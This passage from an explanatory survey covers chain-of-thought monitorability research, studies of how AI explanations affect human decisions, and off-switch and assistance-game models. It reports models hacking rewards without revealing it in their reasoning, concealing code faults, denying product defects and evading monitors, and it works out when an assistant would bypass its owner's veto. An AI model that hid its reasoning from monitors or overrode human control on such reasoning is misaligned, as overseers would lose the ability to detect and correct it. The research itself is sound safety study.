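A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of the layers below it. This limits how many steps, each depending on the one before, the model can carry out before it has to produce a token. Suppose the limit were four steps and a problem took twelve. The model would fail if it had to answer at once, but it could write down intermediate results after the fourth and eighth steps and read them back as input. When a problem needs more steps than the limit allows, then, part of the computation runs through the text.

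On an easy problem, a model can reach an answer internally and then write a justification for it. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this explains the known cases in which a chain of thought left out what had led to the answer. In their view, the chain of thought is a good basis for monitoring when the model needs it to solve the problem.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) object in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a model may need to write out its reasoning for one part of a task but not another. For example, a model that diagnoses thyroid disease may have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units. The patient's age could then affect the diagnosis in a single pass through the network without being mentioned in the text.

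### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of a model's behaviour. The property may be an outcome, such as whether a program cheats its tests; a step in the process, such as the use of a certain theorem; or an influence on the answer.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) describes a typical test of influence. A model answers a multiple-choice question repeatedly, with and without a hint that a Stanford professor indicates the answer is B, which is wrong. A monitor then reads each response and judges whether the hint made a meaningful difference.

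Suppose the model picks B 10% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it. Of every 50 B answers given after the hint, about 10 would have occurred anyway, so the hint accounts for at least 40. With $p_1$ and $p_0$ as the two rates, that share is

$$R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}=\frac{0.5-0.1}{0.5}=0.8.$$

A monitor reading an informative text should therefore detect the hint's influence in at least 80% of those answers. Let $q$ be the share in which it does. The score also penalises false alarms. Let $s_0$ be the share of responses the monitor clears when there was no hint, and $s_1$ the share it clears when there was a hint but the model chose something else. Then

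$$\text{monitorability}=\min\!\left(1,\frac{q}{R}\right)\times\sqrt{s_0\,s_1}.$$

If $q=0.4$, $s_0=1$ and $s_1=0.81$, the score is $0.5\times 0.9=0.45$. A perfect score is 1.

The false-alarm part is the weaker half of this measure. Bürger and colleagues point out that a hint can push a model towards a third answer, so choosing something other than B doesn't prove that the hint had no influence. They use only the first factor, $\min(1,q/R)$, but a model that listed every fact in the prompt as a reason would then get a full score.

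### Necessary reasoning that leaves things out

In their main experiment, Bürger and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, diagnose patients from records of 22 facts, with ten possible thyroid conditions. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis when it had to answer immediately. For each case, they sampled chains of thought with a given fact in the record and with that fact deleted. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never used either fact as a reason, though some may have repeated it when restating the record.

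They then tested whether these facts had bypassed the text, as age does in the example about units. They took chains of thought written without the fact, stopped each once the model had settled on a diagnosis, inserted the fact into the record and asked for an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have worked by changing what the model wrote, even though the model did not give the fact as a reason. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would want to find this kind of influence but could not detect it by reading the text.

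The tasks were harmless and the models fairly small, with at most 31 billion weights. Bürger and colleagues still expect the text to be monitorable when a model has to spend many consecutive steps mainly on what the monitor is looking for. A complicated plan for sabotage might require this, but a slight bias in a diagnosis does not.

### Rewarding the answer and rewarding the text

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and training adjusts its weights to make high-reward attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on the answer, writing clearly does not increase it, so private shorthand and missing steps can persist as long as the answers are right.

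A developer could reward chains of thought that look honest and harmless, but a model can earn that reward by changing its text without changing its behaviour. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that training a model against a monitor can preserve misbehaviour while making it harder to see in the text. The remaining option is to leave the text ungraded, and two studies from 2026 measure the effects of doing so.

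Xiong and colleagues studied the favourable case, in which a program checks each answer and the rewards are accurate. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for 800 steps on mathematics, code, science or checkable instructions, and on mixtures of these. Earlier researchers had noticed that monitorability often rises early in such training, even without being rewarded. It rose here too, with gains over the first 300 steps, averaged over both models, ranging from 0.06 for science to 0.17 for instructions. Over the next 500 steps, monitorability fell by 0.04 from its early peak in mathematics training but rose by 0.09 with the full mixture.

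Instruction data helped most. Including it in the mixture raised the best score from 0.54 to 0.63 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.50 for the DeepSeek model. Adding it as a separate final stage raised the scores to 0.64 and 0.57, although that schedule ran for 1,200 steps instead of 800.

Monitorability did not reliably improve with performance. For the DeepSeek model, the two rose together in mathematics but often moved in opposite directions elsewhere. For Qwen3-4B, the relation was negative in mathematics and positive in code. Training on instructions alone made the DeepSeek model much more monitorable but substantially worse at its tasks. A company therefore can't assume that its next, more capable model will be either easier or harder to monitor.

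The scores may also overstate how accurately the models' written reasoning explains their answers. As monitorability rose, the answers drew more on the prompt, as measured by the network's attention, and often less on the reasoning. The tests place their hints in the prompt, so a model that refers to its prompt more often could score better without explaining its answers more accurately. Xiong and colleagues checked this by altering the conclusion of a chain of thought and seeing whether the answer changed to match. This measure agreed with the monitorability score on most tasks for Qwen3-4B, but less consistently for the DeepSeek model.

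Both models were also more monitorable on easier problems, which fits poorly with the idea that difficulty forces a model to write out its reasoning. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model may fall back on the hint, without working anything out, when a problem is too hard for it. Difficulty would then improve monitorability only while the model can still solve the problem by writing out its reasoning.

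### When the reward is wrong

Rewards are often inaccurate in practice, because nobody can write a perfect check for a complicated task. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, made rewards wrong on purpose. They trained gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B on three tasks:

- The prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it.
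- The model compared two responses that people had rated as equally good, but the reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini.
- The model wrote code, but the reward went to programs that passed some of the tests and failed others.

Each of these models had a control trained on the correct reward. Reward hacking means earning a reward by doing something other than the task. The models with wrong rewards hacked the reward in 87% of their responses on average, and the controls did so in 5%.

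The chains of thought gave little sign of the hacking. A monitor based on GPT-5.6 Luna caught only 18% of the hacks. Monitorability averaged 0.13 and never exceeded 0.31 for any model and task. On the first task, the reasoning covered how to stay within the word limit, but the answer was up to three times the limit. On the coding task, the reasoning in some runs shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A weaker monitor scored only 0.09 lower on average, so the main problem was information missing from the reasoning rather than the monitor's failure to understand it.

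Monitorability stayed low while hacking increased, so the study is stronger evidence that the misbehaviour was hard to see all along than that readable text became less readable. The tasks may partly explain this, because writing too much takes no planning and a model therefore doesn't need to reason about it in writing.

As a remedy, Yan and Hewitt also propose having another language model infer what the reward favours from examples of high- and low-reward answers. They repeated the training with this description added to half of the prompts, and trained the model to reproduce the resulting reasoning when the description was absent. The monitor then caught 85% of hacks, and average monitorability rose to 0.37. The hack rate fell only to 79%, but the written reasoning now usually revealed the hacking, so a developer could correct the reward. The monitor also raised more false alarms about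 correctly trained models, especially when the task was to compare responses.

### Training the text to predict the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward the text directly, but for being informative about the output instead of for looking good. For a prompt $x$, the model writes several chains of thought $z_1,\dots,z_n$, each followed by an output $o_i$. The reward for the $i$-th text is

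$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log P(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}P(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right],$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output. Suppose there are four texts and the output is a single token. If its probability is 0.8 after its own text and 0.2 after each of the others, the average is 0.35 and the reward is $\ln(0.8/0.35)\approx 0.83$. If all four texts read "Output code", the output is equally probable after each and the reward is zero.

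This training uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular one. But the model could still make its text informative by writing in a private code. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalise the model when the outputs that follow a given text change, which discourages it from giving old words new meanings but does not rule this out. They also concentrate the reward on the least informative texts, because the average could be good even if a few texts were useless.

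They tried the method on three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative. One was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that wrote faulty code and concealed the faults. Before the repair, 86.3% of its programs were hacks, and a monitor caught 1.4% of them. Afterwards, 26.6% were hacks, and the monitor caught 37.4% of them while wrongly flagging 3.9% of the other programs. Undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%. Another was a version of gpt-oss-120b that acted as a customer-support agent and denied product defects. It denied them in 55.6% of the relevant conversations before the repair and 24.5% afterwards, and the monitor's detection rate rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

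Much of the improvement came from better behaviour. The coding model mostly learned to write different chains of thought that already led to correct code before the repair. That is welcome, but it means the method does more than uncover what a model was going to do anyway. Anwar and colleagues also induced each fault themselves, and they leave open whether the method works on faults that arise naturally in stronger models.

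### What readable reasoning costs

The third model was a version of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to keep its reasoning short. On a set of hard science questions, its average chain of thought shrank from about 71 sentences to 24. A language model rated each text from 0 to 4 for completeness and legibility, and the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The repair recovered part of that loss in exchange for longer texts:

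| Questions | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On the science questions, recovering 56% of the lost monitorability gave up about 20% of the savings, compared with 56% under a proportional exchange. On the mathematics questions, the exchange was slightly worse than proportional, and the recovery falls well short of the "most or all" claimed in the paper's abstract.

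OpenAI had found a similar trade-off in 2024, when it trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a weaker model could check. The solutions became easier for people to verify, but the model was less accurate than one trained only to be correct.

In December 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI compared models of different sizes and found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could match a larger one reasoning briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computing overall. Computing per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so a model a quarter of the size that writes six times as many tokens needs about one and a half times as much computing in total.

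The same work found that longer chains of thought are generally more monitorable, but length alone does not guarantee monitorability. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares two Google models and finds them similarly monitorable, although one writes less. When Xiong and colleagues doubled the length allowed during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29. They suspect the extra room encouraged diffuse and repetitive reasoning.

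Some designs use less computing by moving reasoning out of the text. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, reports that part of GPT-6 Astra's network uses recurrent depth, a method in which a block of layers feeds its output back into itself several times before the model produces a token. Studies that Kahn cites found that such networks can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. But the loops raise the number of steps a model can take without writing. If they raised the limit in the earlier example from four steps to twelve, the model could solve the whole problem without writing anything down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the method to keep the reasoning legible. Several critics worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further.

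### Practice at OpenAI

OpenAI's policy is to hide chains of thought from the automated graders that set rewards, so that training puts no direct pressure on the text. In 2026 it disclosed that graders had accidentally seen them in some of the training of recent models, but argued that this had not damaged monitorability. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The policy removes one source of pressure, but most of the hacking in Yan and Hewitt's experiment went undetected even though the graders saw only the outputs.

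OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers pushed it to. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths, so shorter texts alone probably don't explain it. OpenAI has not attributed the decrease to recurrent depth. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on the architecture.

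OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If those flags depended partly on the chain of thought, a less revealing chain of thought would also lower the count. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that not observing failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh the absence of failures alongside the limits of monitoring.

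OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. *Beyond Training* (2026) documents that outside developers see only a summary of it. The model's activations are an obvious place to look. Anwar and colleagues tried to predict from partial chains of thought whether a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model would give a harmful reply. On one benchmark, where guessing scores 50%, two monitors that read the text reached 61% and 64%. A simple probe on the activations reached 71%, though it had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples.

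## What explanations do to people's decisions

A safety team reads a chain of thought to look for problems, but a loan officer or doctor who gets advice from a machine-learning system has a case to decide, and the explanation is one more thing to read. Designers hope the explanation will prevent over-reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is wrong. This works only if the person reads the explanation, uses it to judge whether the advice is sound, and replaces bad advice with a better answer.

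Any of these steps can fail. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, cite research in which users considered explanations a waste of time. Few people inspect the evidence in the sources a chatbot links to, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Those who do read an explanation may be persuaded by a good argument for a wrong answer, or may focus on the explanation so closely that they miss something odd about the case. A person who rightly distrusts the advice still has to find the right answer. Ruling out one of two options leaves only the right one, but ruling out one of eight leaves seven to choose from.

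### A small gain that hides a larger loss

Suppose a system advises hospital staff on whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and its advice is right 85% of the time. Without explanations, the staff accept 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 95% and 85%. Since there are only two options, anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer. If $p$ is the share of advice that is right, and $a$ and $w$ are the shares of right and wrong advice that people accept, the team's accuracy is

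$$pa+(1-p)(1-w).$$

Without explanations this comes to $0.85\times0.90+0.15\times0.40=82.5\%$, and with them to $0.85\times0.95+0.15\times0.15=83.0\%$. Accuracy has risen by half a point, but the share of wrong advice that the staff catch has fallen from 40% to 15%. In 2,000 cases, the mistakes would be:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected | 170 | 85 |
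| Wrong advice accepted | 180 | 255 |
| All wrong decisions | 350 | 340 |

A hospital that kept staff in place to catch the machine's errors would have far fewer of them caught, and could not tell this from its accuracy figures. The system alone would score 85%, which is higher than either team. If the explanations persuaded staff to accept all of the advice, the team would also score 85%, its best result yet, but would catch no errors.

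The half-point gain would also disappear if the system became slightly less accurate. With these acceptance rates, explanations help only if the advice is right more than about 83.3% of the time. If the hospital began to see a different kind of patient and the system's accuracy fell to 70%, the staff would score 75% without explanations and 71% with them.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

The best-known early experiments on this problem used models that people could read directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four randomised experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model's prediction was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some people saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments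 and predictions, so any difference between the groups' estimates must have come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw a two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions on ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. Everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

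The last apartment tested whether people would correct a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, priced it far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in the second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to ordinary American levels. The published test statistics imply a gap of roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. These effects are small, but designers had expected people who saw the weights to correct the price more.

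Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people shown the weights had too much to look at and so missed the odd combination of rooms. People who could predict the model's output well may also have anchored on its high price estimate before making their own. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose predicting a model's output as a test of understanding, but people who can do this evidently won't always notice when the output is absurd.

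The readable weights did help the researchers, who saw from them that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the trap accordingly. The doctors who explained the asthma rule were also examining the model itself. A person with one apartment to price or one patient to treat has much less reason to look for faults in a formula.

### Explanations compared with a confidence score

In many earlier studies, people became more accurate when they saw a system's explanations, but the system alone would have done better. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone got 51.1% right, people with the system's help 74.6%, and the system alone 87.0%. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate, so that each had a chance to correct the other's mistakes. Participants judged whether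 beer reviews and book reviews were positive, and answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test (LSAT). The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 in each group completed the work.

All the assisted groups saw the system's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, with words highlighted in the reviews and a short written argument given for the logic questions. On beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the system got 84%. People who saw the system's answers and confidence scores got 89%, and those who also saw highlights for the predicted answer got 88%, which was not a significant difference. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either.

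That average hid opposite effects. Explaining the system's preferred answer tended to make people more accurate when the system was right. When it was wrong, the explanations made people less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions, but about 5% more accurate on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the system's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to most people, who may have learned to trust it less.

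People liked some of the explanations anyway. The most popular version for beer reviews showed highlights chosen by an expert, and 70% of its users called the system's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the system's confidence. A company that judged its display by a user survey would probably have adopted the highlights.

### Clinicians with a biased model

A stricter test is to give professionals a faulty model and see whether explanations protect them from its errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, did this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes.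 They diagnosed two patients without a model. For another six they had a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model with a systematic bias. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. Explanations may therefore have recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would leave the clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without a model.

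According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed the biased model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which could have warned the clinicians. In this study, explanations did not make over-reliance worse, but they failed to prevent it. Most likely, clinicians read the explanations but did not use them to judge the model, since it is much harder to recognize that a model has learned something silly from a highlighted patch of bone than from a written rule.

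A smaller experiment with an unbiased model also found little benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with a model's prediction. Heat maps added another 0.8 points, which was not significant.

### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with a system's help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the person or the system alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers put less effort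 into studying them.

The relative skill of the person and the system mattered far more. Where people alone were better than the system, working together improved on both by 0.46. Where the system was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the system alone. This may be because people who are good at a task can also tell when advice is bad. In one of the pooled experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the system with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the same kind of system 73%, but together they reached only 69%.

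Nearly all of these experiments used systems older than today's chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They found much the same pattern in 1,955 results from 420 papers: people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

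This time, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, since the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways from those without. And if the AI is better than the person, an explanation can produce such a gain just by leading the person to agree with the AI more often, as in the X-ray example.

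### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent argument for any answer, including a wrong one. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that such explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also reports more reliance without better average accuracy. People took longer to decide, and their times varied more, which would matter in an emergency department.

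Other recent results show less harm. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations did little or no damage compared with those in the invented hospital, where that share fell from 40% to 15%, but they did not help people catch errors either.

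*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of text. High-school graduates, in groups of 25, each received eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. They judged whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus for judging well.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
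|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In these figures, people who saw the full chain of thought accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw nothing, which doesn't support the abstract's claim that chains of thought persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Showing people arguments on both sides seems to help them catch errors the most, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. That makes the standard error of a difference between two groups at least seven points, about as large as the improvement. The main text reports no significance tests.

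Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, which another model had written afterwards, and for only 56.5% of the chains of thought. When people found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. People can evidently use a confusing explanation as a warning that the answer may be wrong. Something similar may have happened in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, where people reading radiology reports moved to the right answer after seeing an explanation of the AI's wrong one.

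*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success for explanations. Eighty people answered LSAT questions with AI advice that was right 60% of the time. Participants scored 48.5% with the advice alone and 72.5% when it came with explanations by ChatGPT-5, well above the AI's own 60%. With explanations, they accepted 89.2% of the right advice, compared with 62.5% without them, and replaced 47.5% of the wrong advice with the correct answer, compared with 27.5%.

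On visual puzzles, explanations gave no such benefit. In a study of 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%, but their confidence rose. In another study, with 20 people in each group, those who saw written explanations found the right answer after wrong advice 16.2% of the time. This was the lowest rate of any assisted group, though the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance.

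### Making errors cheap to find

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that explanations help people decide well mainly when people can use them to verify the answer. That would account for the contrast in Cohen and colleagues' results. A reader can check an argument about a logic question line by line against the question, but has to translate a paragraph about a visual pattern back into shapes before checking it. However, the groups were small, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

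A 2023 maze experiment by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues supports the same idea. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong route much easier to spot. The refusal letter with the planted debt entry also makes an error easy to spot, since the applicant only has to compare one number with her bank statement.

Links to sources can do the same for factual questions, and Kim and colleagues found that they reduced reliance on wrong answers. But someone has to follow the links. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), people rely less on bad advice when checking is more worthwhile to them. An employer that pays staff by the number of cases they close therefore discourages the checking that explanations and links are meant to support.

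Giving the case against an answer is another way to make errors easier to find, and users seem to tolerate it. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people rated 72.4% of the two-sided explanations helpful. But in an earlier experiment with about four times as many people per group, Bansal and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from highlighting the evidence for the two leading answers rather than for only one.

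### Asking people to decide first

Designers can withhold a model's advice until the person has given an answer. In the third apartment experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model. Those who could see its weights now corrected its mistakes about as well as those who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people noticed the odd apartments when they had to price them unaided. This method takes longer, since everyone had to estimate every apartment twice.

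Users tend to dislike designs that make them deliberate before accepting a system's advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several of these designs, including one that asked people for a decision first and one that made them wait for the advice. The designs reduced over-reliance, but people gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced it most. *Is That Clear?* describes the same tension between deliberation and user satisfaction in this line of research.

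Deciding first can also make people stick with their own answers. In the study of 27 puzzle-solvers, everyone answered before seeing advice from an AI they were told was right about 76% of the time. Even after seeing the advice, they were right only 49.8% of the time. When their answer differed from the AI's, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer.

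A warning on selected cases takes less time. In the fourth apartment experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more than people who didn't see the message, and seeing the model's weights no longer made a significant difference. But the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. A real system would need a separate method to detect such cases, and people may start to ignore the warnings if too many are false alarms.

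### Showing uncertainty

Bansal and colleagues found that confidence scores improved people's accuracy as much as explanations did, and scores take less time to read. They also combined the two by having the system explain only its preferred answer when it was confident, and the runner-up as well when it was unsure. People then agreed with the system less often when it was unsure, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because people who distrust an answer cannot always find a better one.

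In the puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, people who saw a probability for every possible answer recovered from 37.5% of the AI's errors, against 16.2% for people who saw written explanations. They accepted slightly less of its good advice (75.8% against 84.2%). They also rated the display clearer (4.42 out of 5 against 3.50), so showing probabilities did not reduce satisfaction here. On the LSAT questions, the probabilities did not improve accuracy, which was 47.0% with them and 48.5% with the advice alone.

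*Is That Clear?* reports that a chatbot can lower people's reliance on its answers by expressing doubt in the first person, with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". This helps only if the chatbot expresses doubt mostly when its answers are wrong. In 2025, Jessica Bo and colleagues tested several ways of discouraging over-reliance on language models. They found that these methods reduced over-reliance but did not make people better overall at choosing which advice to take.

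Confidence scores can also be used to choose which cases a person sees. Cohen and colleagues used the answers of the puzzle-solvers who saw probabilities to calculate that accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if the AI's answer had stood whenever its first choice was clearly ahead of its second, and the person's answer had stood otherwise. Nobody has yet used this rule in their experiments, and it would remove people from the cases in which the system is confidently wrong.

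A confidence score cannot flag those cases. The pneumonia model, for example, could have given a high confidence score to its prediction that asthmatic patients were at low risk.

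## Serving people's preferences without losing safety

A doctor who gets a model's advice still makes the decision, but a machine that acts by itself, such as a software assistant that can spend its owner's money, needs an incentive to let a person stop it. A fixed objective gives the machine an incentive to resist being switched off, because it usually cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Stuart Russell and his colleagues try to remove that incentive by making the machine uncertain about what people want, which is the second of Russell's three principles.

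### A payoff that only the person knows

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine work for the same payoff, but only the person knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) writes the payoff as $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the actions of the person and the machine, and $\theta$ stands for the person's preferences. Both players know the probability of each value of $\theta$ in advance, but only the person observes its actual value. Because they share the payoff, the machine benefits from learning the preferences and the person benefits from teaching them, even though neither task is set as a goal.

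The machine revises its probabilities as it watches the person. A kitchen robot that sees its owner lay six places should raise its estimate of the probability that she wants dinner for six. The size of the increase should depend on her habits, since the six places are weak evidence if she always lays six. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states formally that what the machine learns from an action depends on everything the person might have done in other circumstances.

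Uncertainty also makes the machine cautious. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a machine solving such a game generally avoids changing things whose value to the person it doesn't know. For example, a robot sent to fetch water would go around a vase if it didn't know whether anyone cared about the vase.

Early assistance games allowed only a few possible sets of preferences. *AssistanceZero* (2025) used the building game Minecraft, where the person might want any of about $10^{400}$ structures. The assistant could see the blocks but not the plan. When helping a simulated person build a structure it had not seen before, the assistant completed 27% of the structure itself.

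### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem of control to one decision. A machine can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either let it go ahead or switch the machine off.

Suppose a software assistant is considering a non-refundable flight. It estimates that the booking is worth $+10$ to its owner with probability 0.9, if the dates suit her, and $-20$ with probability 0.1, if they don't. Switching itself off is worth 0. Booking at once is worth

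$$0.9\times10+0.1\times(-20)=7.$$

If the assistant asks first and the owner never makes a mistake, she approves the good booking and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth

$$0.9\times10+0.1\times0=9.$$

The gain of 2 is the average loss that her veto prevents. The general result follows in the same way. For an action of unknown value $U$, a faultless person replaces every negative value with zero, and

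$$E[\max(U,0)]\geq\max(E[U],0).$$

Waiting is therefore always at least as good as both acting and switching off. It is strictly better than both whenever the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, even if it is 99% sure that the action is good. This gives the machine a reason to keep its off switch working, although its program contains no rule about switches.

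People do make mistakes, however. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of waiting for a person who errs at any given rate. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whichever kind of booking it is, waiting is worth

$$0.9(1-e)\times10+0.1e\times(-20)=9-11e.$$

This falls below 7 once $e$ exceeds $2/11$, or about 0.18, so an assistant that estimated its owner's error rate at 20% would book without asking.

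Stopping good bookings reduces the value of waiting much more than approving bad ones does. Let $v$ be the probability that she stops a good booking and $m$ the probability that she lets a bad one through. Waiting is then worth $9(1-v)-2m$, and it beats acting when $9v+2m<2$. The assistant would have no reason to bypass an owner who approved every bad booking but never stopped a good one, but it would have a reason to bypass one who caught every bad booking and also stopped a quarter of the good ones. Accordingly, when *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine in an assistance game accepts shutdown, one of its conditions is that the person does not ask for a shutdown when none is needed.

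### What deferring costs

Deference protects people when a machine has misjudged what they want, but it also means the machine follows their mistaken orders. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. The car can already determine what it should do, and the child would probably press the switch for no good reason, so ignoring the child is both safe and valuable.

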